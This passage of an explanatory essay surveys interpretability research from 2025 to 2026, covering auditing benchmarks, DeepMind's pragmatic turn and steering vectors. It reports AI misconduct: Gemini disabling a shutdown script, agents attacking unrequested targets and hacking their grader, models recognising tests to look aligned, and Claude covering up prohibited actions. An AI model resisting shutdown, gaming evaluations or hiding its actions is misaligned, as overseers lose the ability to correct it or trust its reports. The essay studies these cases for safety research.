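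Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools more systematically in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had a helper model write many pieces of text for the target model to continue. This tool needed no access to the target model's internals.

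SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. On one group of models that were easier to audit, the interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On harder models, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent do worse. This was partly because the agent did not always use a tool enough or recognise the useful evidence in its output, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

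Even the best tool missed the planted behaviour 42 percent of the time. *AuditBench* can't provide a false alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted fault. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Amodei's later essays and the 2027 goal

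Amodei's forecast of AI progress has held up fairly well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he still expected a "country of geniuses" if existing trends continued for another year or two. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

His policy requests have changed more. In January 2026 he was still calling for export controls on chips, safety research and transparency rules, as Semafor reported. By June he thought disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted outside experts to test models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and he wanted this testing to be mandatory. He also wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He still supported export controls but did not mention interpretability.

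In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the slowdown he had doubted was possible. He argued that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. One reason for the change was AI's growing role in building its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. In 2025 Amodei had expected the "smoking gun" to come from interpretability, but he was persuaded by things AI systems had done, which people could observe without looking inside them. Incidents like this also begin to supply the confirmed cases the field lacked, although researchers still have to work out what inside the model caused them.

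In 2025 Amodei hoped that an American lead of one or two years would provide time, but the lead now looks shorter. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objected that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead could cover that, so he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. Lifland was replying to the November essay, but his objection applies equally to the 2025 plan.

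Amodei acknowledged a weakness in the case for disclosure. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but he said "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access to AI companies, similar to what an employee has.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still treated developers' ability to look inside a model as one factor in whether they lose control of it, along with careful training and a willingness to hold the model back.

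Anthropic's safety roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, does not mention the 2027 goal. In February the company had set a more modest goal, now archived in *Previous goals*, which included using interpretability in its pre-release assessments by October in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal and high confidence in the rest. It warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the release schedule allowed.

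Anthropic wrote in the October update that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and that all recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. It then retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. It did not report whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural tests missed, the standard it had set in February.

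The 2027 goal is even harder to judge, because Amodei never specified which problems counted or what detection rate would count as reliable. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from its long-term focus on full understanding, as Jack Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

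## From full understanding to narrower uses (2025 and 2026)

Neel Nanda, who by then led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had given up on full understanding more than a year before that. In 2025 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He no longer expected interpretability to reliably rule out deception, but thought no other method would either. He considered interpretability more likely to help with safety than he had in 2022, when the list of 19 arguments appeared, but expected it to help less.

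A tool that cannot certify that a model is safe can still be one check among several. Suppose, for illustration, that reading a model's written reasoning misses 20 percent of deceptive models and a probe misses 30 percent. If the two fail independently, only 6 percent of deceptive models get past both. If every deceptive model that passes the first check also passes the probe, the figure stays at 20 percent. Interpretability adds to the other checks only if it catches deceptive models that they miss.

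### DeepMind's pragmatic approach

In December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed by progress towards that goal, both their own and other people's. SAEs still left part of the activations unexplained, with no sign that the error would go away. When researchers disable one component of a network, others may take over its job, so the experiment understates what the disabled component did. Models also now wrote out long chains of reasoning, choosing words partly at random and calling outside tools, which made their computation much harder to trace.

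The useful results of the previous few years had all come from partial understanding. The team thought that a network has some clear structure, which explains the main patterns in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers had barely begun to understand. It did not rule out reaching full understanding with more time and money, but argued that pursuing it should be one of several approaches, and that an additional researcher would probably do more good on problems with measurable results. There were also more such problems than before, because models had begun to recognise tests and exploit flaws in how developers scored them.

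The pragmatic method starts from a "North Star", the team's term for a goal that would help people prepare for AGI. Researchers cannot test methods on models that do not exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal.

| Goal for future models | Proxy task on current models |
|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Find a behaviour that depends on recognising a test, and suppress it |
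| Identify hidden goals | Plant a known goal in a model and have researchers who do not know it try to extract it |
| Control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue | Train on data where every example has the cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

The team had learned the value of such tasks from its work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The later comparison with linear probes was more informative because it tested a specific prediction, that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, and the prediction mostly failed.

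Without such tests, researchers can easily persuade themselves that an explanation is right. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the field with brain imaging, where researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Probes, SAEs and even causal experiments can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. A proxy task is a less formal test, since an explanation that fits anything will not help anyone predict or change what a model does.

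Proxy tasks can mislead too. The DeepMind team pointed out that a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. One commenter had a similar worry about prefill attacks, in which researchers force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". These worked well on current models, but the commenter expected more capable ones to recognize them, and preferred to test methods on models that researchers had deliberately made aware of the trick. Nanda's team was wary of artificial models because their quirks might not carry over to real ones.

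### Simple tools, and explaining one incident at a time

The team also advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, even if these did not involve a model's internals. Its example was an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. After learning that it would be shut down if it requested the next problem, the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

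The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning to see why it had acted as if to protect itself. Gemini seemed confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they tested this explanation by stating clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. The explanation may not hold for every model, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

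Establishing why a model misbehaved is one of the main theories of change in the team's companion post. If a model puts a security flaw into important code, the model's developer needs to know whether it was scheming or made a mistake, because the two call for very different responses. Explaining one action on one input is much easier than meeting the standard of enumerative safety, which required a claim about every possible input, but it only helps once somebody has noticed the action.

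The companion post's other theories of change are similarly limited in scope, and none depends on proving that a model is safe. Probes reuse computation that the model performs anyway, so a developer can run them constantly and send suspicious cases to a check that uses more resources. Researchers can compare a model before and after safety training to see what the training changed. They can also adjust a model's internals during training to steer it away from learning something unwanted, although the team expected that enough training pressure would defeat any such method.

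### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The DeepMind team's lead example came from Anthropic. By the team's account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0 percent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, an unexpected drop from earlier models. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the simplest version, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, here whether the situation looks like a test, and take the difference between the activations:

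v = h(test) − h(no test)

While the model works on a new problem, they replace each activation h with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The vector used on Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts. With that vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of tests. SAEs did no better than this much simpler method, although researchers had hoped SAEs would find cleaner directions for abstract concepts like this one.

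The result is good evidence that the original 0 percent was unreliable, but weaker evidence that 8 percent is the true rate. The vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could cause the behaviour it seems to reveal. The DeepMind team did not think this had happened but called it an important possibility to check. The choice of vector also matters, since several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. The tests were also highly contrived, so neither figure shows how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

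### Gao's defence of full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao gave two main reasons for understanding a model's mechanisms. The first is that this understanding helps when several explanations fit the model's outward behaviour, such as when it might be scheming. Gao compared behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once.

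The second reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. A developer who knows why an alignment method works has some idea of which changes would break it. Gao thought many pragmatic methods were certain to break eventually and that their users were hoping the methods would last long enough.

Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks measurable results, and pointed to OpenAI's research on sparse circuits. Most neurons in an ordinary language model connect to many others, so even a simple behaviour can involve a large part of the network. The researchers trained models from scratch with far fewer connections, then looked for the small set of parts responsible for a given behaviour.

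For comparison, Gao used a well-known circuit from 2022 that chooses the right one of two names to complete a sentence. It contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation left out the model's other main type of layer. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity, a reduction of around 250 times. A person could often understand the whole of one of these smaller circuits in a day.

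To check that a circuit was sufficient, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values taken over general training text and confirmed that the model could still do the task. Earlier work had averaged over examples of the task, which is a weaker test because those averages still contain whatever the examples have in common. If every example mentions two people, for instance, the average activation can still carry that information to the rest of the network.

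The experiment used models built to be easy to understand, and Gao could only guess that the techniques would extend to existing models. Parts chosen at random from the sparse models were much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. Gao accepted that the approach could not scale to the most advanced models, and named a fully interpretable GPT-1, a small model from 2018, as a possible next step. Every existing technique scored zero on the strictest measures of understanding that Gao's field could devise.

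More encouraging evidence for the ambitious aim appeared in autumn 2026. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons had looked incomprehensible largely because of flaws in old model designs and weak tools. Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early image circuits and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer believes that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range as separate units. About 90 percent of the units examined had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an earlier model.

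If this holds up, researchers can study a network directly and may not need SAEs. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activations. testingthewaters (2026) noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also only part of the task, because a model's behaviour depends on how millions of neurons work together.

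### What full understanding would allow

A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" meant and what it would enable. The commenter thought it was impossible if it meant that one person could answer any question about a model, because a model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. Giving the person plenty of time for each question would not help, because to be certain of an answer they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which would require examining all the detail anyway.

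That leaves answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter doubted that even these would be much more reliable than answers from pragmatic methods, because components that compensate for one another had made it hard in practice to argue for such answers. If ambitious researchers settle for partial answers, it is also unclear how they differ from pragmatic ones. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they seemed especially likely to produce new tools and to apply to future kinds of AI.

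Another commenter gave a clearer reason to keep both. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then train the model to reduce it, which also rewards the model for hiding the signal. Someone who understands what causes the behaviour can fix the cause, and may have a tool that is harder to fool. The commenter also thought "promising" should include research that might produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

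### Whether researchers should know the use in advance

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability against Segerie in 2023, objected to the reasoning behind DeepMind's change of direction. Commenting on the announcement, he argued that thinking about theories of change and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo feared that pragmatic interpretability would become a branch of engineering, or drift into collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

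Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that many people sincerely believe incremental work can greatly reduce the risk. Ngo did not deny that it might, but thought this would involve getting lucky, and preferred work that would let people know in advance that it had succeeded.

The DeepMind team had anticipated part of this objection in an appendix to its announcement. It conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wanted some of the field to pursue it, but thought researchers already did too much of it because they enjoyed it. The team thought the hard part was identifying the great ideas, and that frequent feedback helped. It suggested that researchers explore freely for about two weeks, then look for an objective test of their findings. They could continue without one, but should decide to do so deliberately.

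Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for undirected research, because we rarely remember the people whose curiosity led nowhere. But DeepMind's lead example, the Sonnet 4.5 work, partly supports Ngo. It began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking final results but not particularly helpful during the research. The DeepMind team replied that Lindsey's group had unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

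*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises a related problem. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than prompting the model, yet under the pragmatic approach it has to beat prompting on the same task. Over time, only methods that pass this test survive, whether or not they teach anyone how models work. Losing the methods that explain models but fail the test would be serious if simpler methods stopped working, and by late 2026 one of the most useful simpler methods was under strain.

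### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Reading Gemini's written reasoning had been enough to explain its resistance to shutdown, but in Anthropic's update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey warned that this method was becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's thinking never appears in text, developers need monitors that read its activations.

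Anthropic's team had previously aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the past year, it had moved mainly to work that it expected to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, wanted their work to be useful within about ten years, though they especially valued results within two to five.

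Another reason for the change was the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted, or which details of the situation influenced it. Anthropic also wanted to predict how its training would shape the alignment of future models.

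The team continued some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training. It no longer tied all of this work to individual components, and had begun to describe models' thinking at several levels of abstraction. So Anthropic, like DeepMind, still wants to understand models, but no longer treats a complete account of their mechanisms as the main way to do so.

### Natural language autoencoders

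One of Anthropic's newer tools shows what this kind of work can offer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a written description, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the difference between the two activations small:

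‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Like an SAE, the system does not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, but it produces text instead of a list of features that they still have to interpret. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they included details that the conversation only implied, such as a user's occupation.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, even in its written reasoning. Anthropic also gave the tool to AI agents on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. In Anthropic's earlier hidden-objectives experiment, the team without access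 to its model's training data had failed.

A fluent description can still be false, because training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation and does not directly reward the verbaliser for being accurate or even understandable. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "the model suspects a test" whenever a prompt involved office emails. The reconstructor could learn that this phrase means office emails and rebuild the activation well, even if the model did not suspect a test. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the verbaliser can invent the thoughts a developer is trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description.

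Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies in other ways, for example by changing the prompt or using a different interpretability technique. Such checks are practical for an audit that produces a few important findings, but people could not check every alarm so carefully if a developer ran the tool on all of a model's conversations.
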